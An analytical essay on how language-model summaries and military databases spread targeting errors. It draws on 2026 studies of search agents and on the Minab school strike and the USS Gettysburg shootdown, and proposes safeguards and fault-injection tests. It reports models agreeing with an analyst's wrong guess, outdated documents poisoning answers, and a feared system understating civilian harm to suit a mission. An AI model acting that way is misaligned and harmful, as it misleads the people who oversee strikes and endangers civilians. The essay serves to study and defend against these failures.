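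Counting the copy as a separate report changes the odds considerably. Suppose that depot and clinic are the only possibilities and equally likely at the start, and that an original report identifies the right one 80% of the time. If the analyst treats all three reports as independent, the chance of a depot is 80%. Without the copy, it is 50%, or slightly less if the analyst allows for the clinic report being newer.

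### Reports that come first or appear twice

The order of search results can change a model's answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models as search agents on questions about invented people and events. The first page of results contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. Moving the document supporting the wrong answer from second place to first raised the share of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5, 26 for Claude Opus 5, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66 for MiniMax M2.5.

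When the researchers supplied all the relevant documents in full, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. The full set also gave the models more evidence than the first page did, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. Still, some models go wrong because of which documents they open. Claude Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer after opening the document that supported the right one, but it didn't open that document in 142 of 200 trials. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened it, but still adopted the wrong answer in 66% of the trials in which it did.

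Two other studies found an advantage for early text in tasks that involved no searching. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports this advantage for Gemma 4, though its size varied widely between conditions. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the same piece of evidence changed Qwen3's stated probability more when it was the first of ten passages than when it came later.

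Language models can favour a repeated claim over one from a more credible source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on pairs of tables that contradicted each other about invented people, places and products. Most of the models favoured a government source over a social media account. When the social media table appeared twice under the same account name, all 13 shifted towards it, by an average of 30 percentage points. Naming two different accounts above a single copy of the table shifted the answers by only 6 points.

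Splitting a report into several records can increase its influence on a language model's answer. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented the same 160 words either as one record or as four records of 40 words. In tests on four small models (Phi-4-mini, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Qwen3), splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four separate sources into one record reduced their influence by about as much. The way a database divides its files can therefore affect the conclusions in a summary.

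### Old facts mixed with new ones

Search software has trouble telling a correction from a repetition. "Building 14 is an arms depot" and "Building 14 is a clinic" differ by only a few words, so their embeddings are close together. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that, on average, contradictions were more similar to the original statement than rewordings were, because changing one value alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. A search therefore tends to return the old fact along with the new one, and the model has to work out which still applies.

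Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how well models do this. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had changed, and looked at questions that a model answered correctly without any documents. Given one outdated document, with no instruction to trust it, a Llama model changed 30% of these answers to wrong ones and a Qwen model 37%. With an instruction to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. A model probably has no independent information about a building like Building 14 with which to check the file.

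Dates alone helped little. The researchers showed four models the same old document with a question dated either before or after the guidance changed, and the answers hardly differed. When the text also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. Guidance usually has an official end date, but nobody recorded when the depot in Building 14 closed.

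*Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) notes that language models answering questions about changing facts may do worse with retrieved text than without it. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) found that contradictions between similar medical abstracts made models' answers less accurate and less consistent.

### What disappears from a summary

A language model summarising conflicting reports can give one version without mentioning the conflict. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B to write three-paragraph reports on 100 topics from web passages that disagreed. They then checked each claim in the reports against every passage. On average, 51% to 54% of the claims were supported by one passage and contradicted by another. With detailed instructions to hedge, name sources and point out conflicts, the figure was still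 between 50% and 56%.

These percentages probably overstate the problem, because the scoring can count a sentence such as "one report describes a depot and another a clinic" as two one-sided claims, even though it discloses the conflict. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues call their results suggestive.

A summary can also look complete but lack dates and sources. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) had two DeepSeek V4 models draft situation reports on five disasters from social media posts, and compared 261 drafts with 121 reports by humanitarian organisations. On Cyclone Idai, the best group of drafts covered 15 standard topics about as fully as the professional reports. But in every comparison, the drafts gave their own date, the issuing organisation and the update number less often than the professional reports did. For the three main disasters, the drafts contained only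 5% to 11% of the official figures from the same day.

Much of that gap comes from the input, since social media posts rarely contain official figures or a report's update number. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models dropped a missing detail or never received it. Either way, a reader can't tell from a full set of headings what is missing beneath them.

Caveats are easy to lose in a summary because a sentence often reads better without them. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) uses the term "overgeneralization" for a summary that draws a broader conclusion than its source. If a summary changes "an observer saw ammunition at Building 14 in March 2016" to "Building 14 stores ammunition", it presents a single sighting from ten years ago as a permanent fact.

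### Answers without enough evidence

Many models give an answer even when nothing in the evidence favours one. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to questions about two tables that gave no grounds for preferring either. Llama-3.1-8B gave this option an average probability of 1.5%, and OLMo-2 32B gave it 0.2%, while Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59%. Newer models differ just as widely. In Xiao and Yu's ordering test, GLM-5 abstained in 89% of trials and Claude Opus 5 in 3%. In that test, however, a further search could have turned up more evidence.

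These experiments show how readily a model commits to an answer, but not whether the claims it rates "85% likely" are true about 85% of the time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can present wrong information confidently, invent justifications and make users more likely to accept a bad recommendation.

### Agreeing with the analyst

An analyst who writes "I think Building 14 is a depot, can you check?" may get a worse answer than one who asks an open question. When Xiao and Yu added a wrong guess of this kind to their questions, accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. They detected no loss for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

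The two GPT models went wrong mainly while searching. When the question included the guess, they were much less likely to find documents that contradicted it. One likely reason is that they put the suggested name into their queries, so the keyword search returned documents containing that name. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 opened the contradicting documents about as often as they did without the guess, but still became less accurate.

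Correct guesses from the user generally improved the model's accuracy, so following the user isn't always a mistake. But if the model tends to agree with whatever the analyst suggests, its agreement doesn't independently confirm the suggestion. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry about a military version of this, in which a system understates civilian harm because an accurate estimate would complicate the mission.

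Earlier searches in the same session can also keep a model following a wrong lead. After ten searches on a wrong lead, Qwen3-Next changed direction in 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after ten irrelevant searches. Seven other models showed a weaker effect, with drops of 4 to 17 percentage points. Starting a new session with a neutral question is an easy precaution.

### Making a summary easier to check

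The better summary of Building 14 gives a source and an observation date for each claim. The model can do this reliably only if the database stores the observation date separately from the report date. Ahmed and colleagues found that ranking recent documents higher reduced errors from outdated text by about 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but with wrong dates, the ranking could favour outdated text. In the Building 14 file, ranking by report date would put the 2026 copy first.

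Software should also group copies before the model receives them. Liu, Zhou and Wang propose merging all records from one origin into a single record that keeps any details the copies add. Their method assumes somebody already knows which records share an origin. They prove that text alone can't always reveal this, since two identical sentences may come from one witness or from two. If the 2026 entry had a field naming the 2016 report as its source, the software could group the two without relying on their text.

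Schuster and colleagues found that telling models not to let simple repetition influence their choice helped, but usually didn't restore the models' original preferences. Retraining one small model, Gemma-3-4B, and prompting it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

Listing contradictions before the conclusion should help, because the model has to set out the conflict before it commits to an answer, and a hurried reader sees the conflict first. But none of these experiments tested the order directly, and the *ConflictScore* results suggest that merely asking a model to mention conflicts achieves little.

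The evidence for a separate checking pass is better. In the same study, Gemini 3.5 Flash compared claims with documents one at a time in 2,293 test cases. It detected 90% of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in 2.3% of the cases without one. When models checked their own answers this way and then tried again, accuracy on a truthfulness test rose from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by 1 to 2.4 percentage points for three other models. Telling the models to weigh the evidence, without the check, produced part of these gains.

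For a possible target, the second pass should look for facts that would rule out a strike, such as signs of a clinic, and show the analyst the original passage. Whether looking for contrary evidence helps depends on the model. When Xiao and Yu told models to search for evidence against their leading answer, accuracy after a wrong guess rose by 30 points for GLM-5 and 23 for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax M2.5 opened more contrary documents but became 10.5 points less accurate. A force would have to test the instruction on the model it uses, and again after every update.

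The checker can also compare the summary's wording with that of its sources. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes suitable questions, such as whether a summary omits "may" or "suggests", or presents a preliminary finding as established.

It is easy to let a model answer "cannot tell", but some models hardly ever give that answer and others give it most of the time. An ordinary program can decide more predictably when to mark a building's use as unknown. It could do so whenever original observations conflict or the latest one is older than the re-check interval. Building 14 meets both conditions, so the program would mark its use as unknown however confidently the model described it.

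### Reading what nobody has time to read

An analyst reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need 25 working days to read 10,000 posts and articles of 300 words each. Several copies of a model working in parallel could process them within hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that, with Maven, 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. That comparison covers far more than reading text, and it measures labour, not accuracy. They also list finding patterns that people miss among AI's potential benefits.

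This ability could help correct old records. Suppose a force has 10,000 sites on file, and public posts or articles contradict the recorded use of 200 of them. A model that performed as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash in the conflict test would flag 180 of these, plus about 225 others by mistake. Analysts could then start with about 400 sites instead of all 10,000. A false flag would take them a few minutes to check, whereas a false "confirmed" in a target file could get people killed. The model would probably do worse on real posts in many languages, and it can't flag a change that nobody wrote about. An enemy could also plant false posts to protect a real depot.

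There is little evidence from actual intelligence work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, describes an evaluation in which models sorted and searched material about cyber threats and wrote structured drafts. None wrote reports good enough for analysts to accept on complex questions, such as who was behind an attack. The survey found no paper that measured whether people made more accurate, faster or better calibrated decisions with this kind of help.

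## Stopping one wrong record from passing every check

The misleading summary of Building 14 presented a copied entry as a confirmation. Several more people would review the target before any strike, and any of them might catch the mistake, but if they all read the same file, they may all approve the target. That would be an error cascade, in which one error passes through the later stages meant to catch it.

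### Five reviewers, one record

Suppose five reviewers check each target file, and each catches 60% of the wrong labels. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given wrong label is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

Now suppose that 30% of the errors are invisible in the record that all five use. The entry for Building 14 might say "arms depot", with correct coordinates, a valid reference number and no blank fields. Even a careful reviewer would find nothing wrong with it, because the evidence of a clinic is in another file. If each reviewer still catches 60% of the visible errors, the share that gets past all five is

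0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4⁵ = 0.307, or about 31%.

| Reviewers | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|
| Five, with independent misses | 1% |
| Five, using a record that hides 30% of errors | 31% |
| Ten, using the same record | 30% |
| Five, plus one who uses a separate source and catches 60% of all errors | 12% |
| Five, plus one who uses a separate source and catches 30% of all errors | 22% |

Doubling the number of reviewers hardly helps, because the figure stays at 30% or more however many people read the same record. Adding one reviewer with a separate source helps much more, even if that reviewer misses most errors.

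The reviewers can't discover the problem by comparing results. Suppose there are 1,000 errors, of which 700 are visible. Two reviewers would each find about 420, and 252 would be on both lists. A standard estimate of the total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, which gives 420 × 420 / 252, or 700. The reviewers would conclude that there are only 700 errors and that five people would miss about seven, when five people would actually miss 307.

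Having many reviewers can also make each one less careful. If each of the five relies on the others and catches only 30% of errors, together they miss 17%, even with no hidden errors and no shared mistakes.

Some reviewers don't check whether the label is correct. A military lawyer may ask whether the law permits an attack on an arms depot at that location, and a weapons planner may ask which munition would destroy it. Both can answer correctly without checking whether the building is still a depot. Six people may therefore approve a file when only one of them, or none, has checked the facts.

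### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The number of dead varies by source. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. ABC News' wire story *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) says more than 165. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) reports that 168 students and 14 teachers died, possibly because it mistook a total death toll for the number of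 students.

Almost everything known about the Pentagon's own investigation comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Bloomberg's reporting is the fullest account, and the Los Angeles Times carries it at length. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* repeat Bloomberg's account, so they don't independently confirm it.

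The change in the site's use is better documented, because commercial satellites photographed it. The school stands on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to an Amnesty International analysis that Livingstone cites, a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Los Angeles Times says the new walls and entrances seem to have been complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

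The error may have been harder to spot because the Guard's installation was still less than 100 yards (about 90 metres) from the school. An analyst who checked only whether the Guard still had a base at Minab could have correctly concluded that it did and left the school's label unchanged. To correct the record, the analyst would also have had to distinguish the school from the base.

### A note in an unconnected system

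Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that at least one American analyst had noticed the change and logged remarks about it in 2019, in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises that reporting, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one.

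The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. According to The Decoder, target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs MIDB, is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, but the change is years behind schedule. In 2020, the GAO warned of long-standing deficiencies. When Bloomberg asked about these flaws, an agency spokesperson referred in general terms to its analysts' thorough work.

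The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, after the wall, the painted school and the play markings had appeared, so their age can't fully explain the mistake. Either nobody looked closely at the images, or the people who approved the target relied on the database label without looking at them.

An analyst's note can't correct a target list that takes its labels from another system. Anyone with access to the note or a reason to examine the images could have seen the error, but perhaps no one who relied on the database entry could. By February 2026 the label was about ten years out of date, far longer than any reasonable interval between checks.

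### How the school became a target

The preliminary finding in March was that Central Command created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report relayed by ARY News. Officials told Bloomberg that staff then entered the school site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets. The site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

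The site should have passed through several reviews. American doctrine describes a sequence of steps, often called the kill chain, that has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that a fixed target usually goes onto a list that Central Command keeps for years, and lawyers can examine it. People review the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images from different dates pixel by pixel. Former officials told Albergotti that it was unclear whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab.

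Reviewers request the image comparison when they already suspect a change, but without it they may have no reason to suspect one. It would have been more useful to run the comparison on every building in the plan and have people examine the ones that had changed.

Target vetting is a separate, optional step that checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used the vetting process.

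The schedule also left less time to raise doubts about targets. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault before Iran could respond, which shortened the period for finalising them. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and checking how each one fitted the operation's aims. People involved in the investigation said that Maven had cut much of this work to several minutes.

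Even a small error rate is dangerous with so many targets. Suppose 1% of the labels on a list of 1,000 targets are wrong, which makes ten errors. Five independent reviewers would let one error through about once in ten such lists, but if they all relied on the same record and it hid 30% of errors, they would let about three through on every list.

Civilian-harm staff might have used other sources. They map the people and buildings around a target, estimate how many civilians are present and look for less risky ways to strike. The Pentagon had built up these teams after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it cut several of them by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all, according to people with direct knowledge. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

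No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the group out of planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory. Nobody knows whether one would have identified the school, but it was one of the few reviews likely to use evidence outside the target file, because mapping nearby civilians requires information about people in the area.

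### People, software and blame

In the first weeks after the strike, many critics blamed AI. On 18 March, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed human analysts. They said the analysts missed changes in satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake because it can read far more material than people can. An internet search could have been enough to find the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings.

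This is a good argument for having software check old records, but it doesn't show that Maven was checking them in February 2026. The site was mislabeled when it entered Maven and still mislabeled when it came out as a recommended target.

The officials involved in the investigation later gave a different emphasis, saying that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why the staff expected this. If the officials are right, it was an error of omission, since nobody has claimed that Maven indicated the label was current. Staff seem to have treated the lack of a warning as evidence that the label was sound, but a system that doesn't check for old data will give no warning even when the data is old.

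Palantir, which makes Maven, said that the data in the system and the job of finding flaws in the intelligence were not its responsibility. It added that no evidence pointed to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract doesn't promise. Palantir has an obvious interest in the question, but its denial is compatible with the officials' account, because software can work as designed while its users depend on a check it doesn't perform.

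After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would rule it out. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already found some anomalies. If that is true, Minab was probably not the only entry with a problem. The anomalies also suggest that such checks were feasible, although they don't prove the checks would have flagged the school.

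Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, puts the responsibility on the command. He said there was no excuse for failing to verify the accuracy of intelligence, according to The Decoder. He also said that targeting had withered as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. Shanahan had told Albergotti in March that overreliance on machine outputs could cut short critical human review. A force with too few experienced targeting staff has more reason to depend on software and fewer people who can tell when it is wrong.

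Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the error began with people and an old database. The school had replaced the military facility before Maven existed, and American target lists contained very old data long before software could rank them. Maven probably carried the wrong label quickly into a very large plan and gave some staff the impression that the label had been checked. More time would have helped only if staff had used it to check sources outside the record. Because the investigation is unpublished, nobody outside the government can tell how much of the failure came from Maven, the schedule or the staffing cuts.

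The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which considered the conduct of the United States as a whole, concluded that the country had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. It reached the same conclusion about a second American strike that day, in Lamerd, which killed 22 people.

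"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, and the mission's report isn't binding. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News. The finding doesn't settle the argument about Maven, and a military has the same duty to verify its targets whether or not it uses software.

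### The unpublished investigation

The preliminary review found that American forces were probably responsible for the strike. ARY News reported in March that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but the government had not publicly done so when Bloomberg published its account months later. President Trump had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile that Iran doesn't have.

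Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the full investigation in March and promised transparency to Congress in May. By June, senators wanted to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the report, according to ABC News. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported further demands for its release. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying CNN, says the military also delayed a separate intelligence review.

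In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited unnamed sources who said that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold the report back until after the elections at the earliest. For months, officials had described the investigation as all but complete, while the Pentagon still said it was ongoing. A defence bill in the House would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon would decide when the report is complete. There was no sign of a public release by early December 2026.

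### USS Gettysburg

The error at Minab had years to spread, but one on the cruiser USS Gettysburg spread within minutes. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the ship's crew fired missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea after mistaking them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two aviators ejected and survived. The second narrowly missed the other jet.

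The Navy published a heavily redacted report of its investigation in December 2025. The report is still much firmer evidence than the anonymous accounts of Minab because it includes statements from the ship's crew and the pilots. A rear admiral from a different carrier group oversaw the investigation, though the Navy was investigating itself. The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and crew members who didn't speak up forcefully enough. It doesn't mention the equipment faults that take up much of the press coverage of the full report.

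The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with them. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* says the ship had rejoined the fight in the Red Sea three days earlier. It took no part in planning the air strikes that the carrier launched that evening against the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen. According to the Marine Corps Times, the air defence briefing for the mission did not reach all units.

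Two systems should have shown the crew which aircraft were friendly. One was IFF, which had been failing intermittently for weeks. Crew members described old replies that stayed on the screen, replies in the encrypted mode that didn't appear at all, and replies that the software didn't match to shared radar tracks. The other was Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft exchange their positions. It had dropped out repeatedly. That evening it was down for about three hours and came back roughly two hours before the shootdown.

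Other sensors helped less than usual. The Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed on board, and it restored full coverage only shortly before firing. The Navy's radar aircraft overhead had radar problems.

Meanwhile, the Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, said this surprised him, and he called his superiors to express concern. As the aircraft returned to the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew then began treating them as incoming missiles.

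The crew could easily have mistaken several symptoms of the same problem for separate pieces of evidence. In an invented example, a friendly jet fails to answer IFF 2% of the time and is missing from the data link 5% of the time. If both systems are working normally and these failures are independent, both happen to a friendly jet only once in 1,000 cases, so seeing both would be strong evidence of a threat. They would be almost no evidence of one if both systems were broken, because nearly every friendly jet would then fail to answer IFF and be missing from the data link.

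The belief that all the jets had landed seemed to rule out the only innocent explanation for an aircraft near the carrier. A correct count of returning aircraft would have contradicted that belief, but the carrier's information hadn't reached the right people on the Gettysburg.

### A fault that the watch didn't know about

According to TWZ, the crew members on duty did not know that the IFF system wasn't working. Others on the ship had seen it fail, but word of the failures had not gone up the chain of command as it should have. It is unclear from public accounts whether one watch forgot to tell the next or nobody had reported that evening's fault. Either way, the crew at the screens interpreted missing replies as if the equipment were working.

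The investigators described this as an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology. As at Minab, people assumed that a system would alert them if something was wrong.

A Navy officer told reporters that the problem of connecting IFF with other systems existed across the fleet, not only on the Gettysburg. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis software and started 15 training initiatives. A fleet-wide problem weakens any explanation based only on the Gettysburg crew's mistakes.

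The investigation nevertheless placed most of the blame on the captain, whom the Navy had replaced within weeks of the shootdown. It found that he had enough information overall to know the decision to fire was wrong, but he had lost his grasp of the situation and his team couldn't help him regain it. People throughout the group also had the information and time to prevent the shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up from poor equipment and limited practice.

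### Warnings that came too late

The Gettysburg fired both missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 GMT. At 23:25, the group's legal officer noticed that a contact identified as an enemy missile carried friendly markings. A voice on the radio then said "Stop shooting at us". According to the Marine Corps Times, the battle watch captain, who was supervising the group's response, went almost five minutes without ordering the ship to hold or cease fire.

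Both missiles had hit or missed well before five minutes had passed. To save the second jet, a warning had to take effect in well under a minute. TWZ reports that people on the ship ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. The investigation also found that the admiral commanding the group should have intervened to prevent the second shot.

The pilot of the second jet switched on the afterburners, and the crew prepared to eject. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

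### What could have stopped the strike on Minab

The system needed a way to get the 2019 note to the target list. A better system would give every site one reference number across all databases and let any analyst who doubts a label put a hold on that number. The software would then suspend the site from all target lists until somebody resolved the doubt. It should also apply the hold to other entries at the same location, since an old record may cover a whole compound and a new note only one building. A planner's copy of the target file has to be checked for holds again just before the order to strike, because it won't include corrections made after it was copied.

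Even a yearly comparison of the two systems would have given staff about six chances to find the note before 2026. A new database such as MARS will help only if it is linked to the notes in other systems, or if staff check the old entries as they transfer them.

Holds would sometimes suspend valid targets. If 5% of 1,000 targets were on hold and each hold took 20 minutes to resolve, the 50 holds would take about 17 hours of work, or roughly two hours for a team of eight. Staff could strike the other 950 targets in the meantime.

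The second safeguard is to check every building on the list against one separate source. For Minab, a recent image, an online map or a business listing could have been enough to catch the error. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. A mismatch should lead to a closer look but not automatically take the site off the list, since an enemy can plant false listings.

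Having many data feeds doesn't guarantee an independent check. Maven combines more than 150 inputs, but catching an error in the label at Minab depended on whether any of them contained independent evidence of how that one building was used, and whether anyone compared that evidence with the label. Palantir's new functions may miss what earlier reviewers missed if they only analyze the intelligence behind the original label, but they could catch errors not visible in the target file if they also search unconnected databases and public sources.

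### What could have stopped the Gettysburg

On the Gettysburg, the next watch needed to know about the IFF fault. A written handover could list each faulty system, when someone last tested it and which evidence the crew should disregard until it works. "IFF intermittent" is too vague for the new watch to know what to do differently, so the entry could instead read "Missing IFF replies are not evidence of a hostile aircraft."

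When equipment fails often, a handover note soon becomes outdated. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites one account of the investigation, according to which the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. At that rate, about three failures would occur during a six-hour watch. The software should therefore test the equipment continually and mark every affected track, so that the warning doesn't depend on someone remembering to pass it on. The note would still be needed for faults that the software can't detect in itself.

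The crew could also have tested the belief that all the carrier's jets had landed by asking the carrier, which knew which ones were still in the air. During a missile attack there may be no time to discuss each contact. The carrier could instead use a voice circuit that doesn't depend on Link 16 to send a running count of its aircraft still in the air. If the count was above zero, the crew would know that an unidentified contact near the carrier might be one of those aircraft.

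The last safeguard is a stop call that anyone can make, including a junior operator, a legal officer or a pilot. The Navy already has a code word, "Bittersweet", for suspected friendly fire, but it only helps if people can act on it without discussing it first. The call should immediately pause firing at the contact in question, and the captain should then have to decide whether to resume. In American air defence, an order to hold fire also tells the crew to stop missiles already in flight from hitting, if the equipment allows it.

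A mistaken call during a real attack could make the ship miss its chance of a second shot, because a cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second comes 2.5 km closer in ten seconds. An enemy might also imitate the call over the radio. Limiting the pause to one contact and a few seconds reduces both risks, because the ship can keep firing at everything else. The crew would have to practise this with the rest of the group, including on radio circuits as crowded as they were that night, to find out whether the person at the firing controls hears the call.

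## Testing the system before use and measuring its errors in service

A written handover or a stop call that seems sound in planning can still fail during a busy night watch. A force can test for this beforehand by running operators and software through a realistic watch, planting errors that only the testers know about, and counting how many go undetected.

### What a classifier test leaves out

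Testing a classifier on known images shows how often its labels match the images, but not whether the images are current, whether the software attaches each label to the right track, or what operators do with a wrong label.

A test of the software alone can favour a classifier that leads to worse decisions in use. Suppose one classifier mislabels 5% of contacts. Because it is nearly always right, its operators rarely question it and correct only 20% of its mistakes, so 4% of contacts keep a wrong label. A second classifier mislabels 10% of contacts, but its display shows the evidence behind each label, and operators correct 70% of its mistakes, so only 3% of contacts keep a wrong label.

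### A test with inserted faults

In a joint test, crews sit at their normal consoles while testers replay recorded traffic whose identity the testers know. Testers randomly assign crews to work with or without the software's advice. Suppose each group sees 1,000 contacts in random order, of which 800 are sound and 200 each contain one of five faults (40 contacts per fault). The results below are invented.

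| Fault | What the testers do | Caught in time without advice | Caught in time with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | Delay a position by 20 seconds and stamp it with its arrival time | 16 | 33 |
| Stale label | Leave the previous aircraft's identity on a reused track number | 16 | 9 |
| Failed IFF feed | Delete friendly aircraft's replies without an alert | 18 | 7 |
| Duplicate | Send the ship's own track back under a new number | 14 | 31 |
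| Contradiction | Make a second sensor show a descent during a climb | 26 | 22 |
| Total, out of 200 | | 90 | 102 |

The crews with advice caught more faults overall, but fewer stale labels and failed IFF feeds. The five faults won't be equally common in service, so the total is a poor guide to how many faults crews will miss there. If 10,000 real contacts included 100 stale labels and ten of each of the other four faults, the crews with advice would miss about 94 faults and the crews without it about 82.

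Testers also need to record how long each correction takes. The share of faults corrected before the deadline is a better measure than the average correction time, which can be low even when some corrections are late and which leaves out faults that nobody corrected. For example, if 180 seconds are available, and nine corrections take 30 seconds each but a tenth takes ten minutes, the average is 87 seconds even though the tenth correction was far too late.

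The test includes 800 fault-free contacts because a crew could catch every fault by rejecting every report. If 1% of reports in service are faulty, a crew that catches 60% of the faulty reports and rejects 5% of the fault-free ones would correctly reject 60 out of 10,000 reports and wrongly reject 495. With that many wrong rejections, the crew would soon start to ignore its own doubts, either by itself or on its commander's instructions.

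Faults in 20% of contacts also make crews unusually alert. People searching for rare objects, such as weapons in luggage, tend to miss a larger share of them when they are rarer. Part of the test should therefore be long watches with one fault in several hundred contacts, or none.

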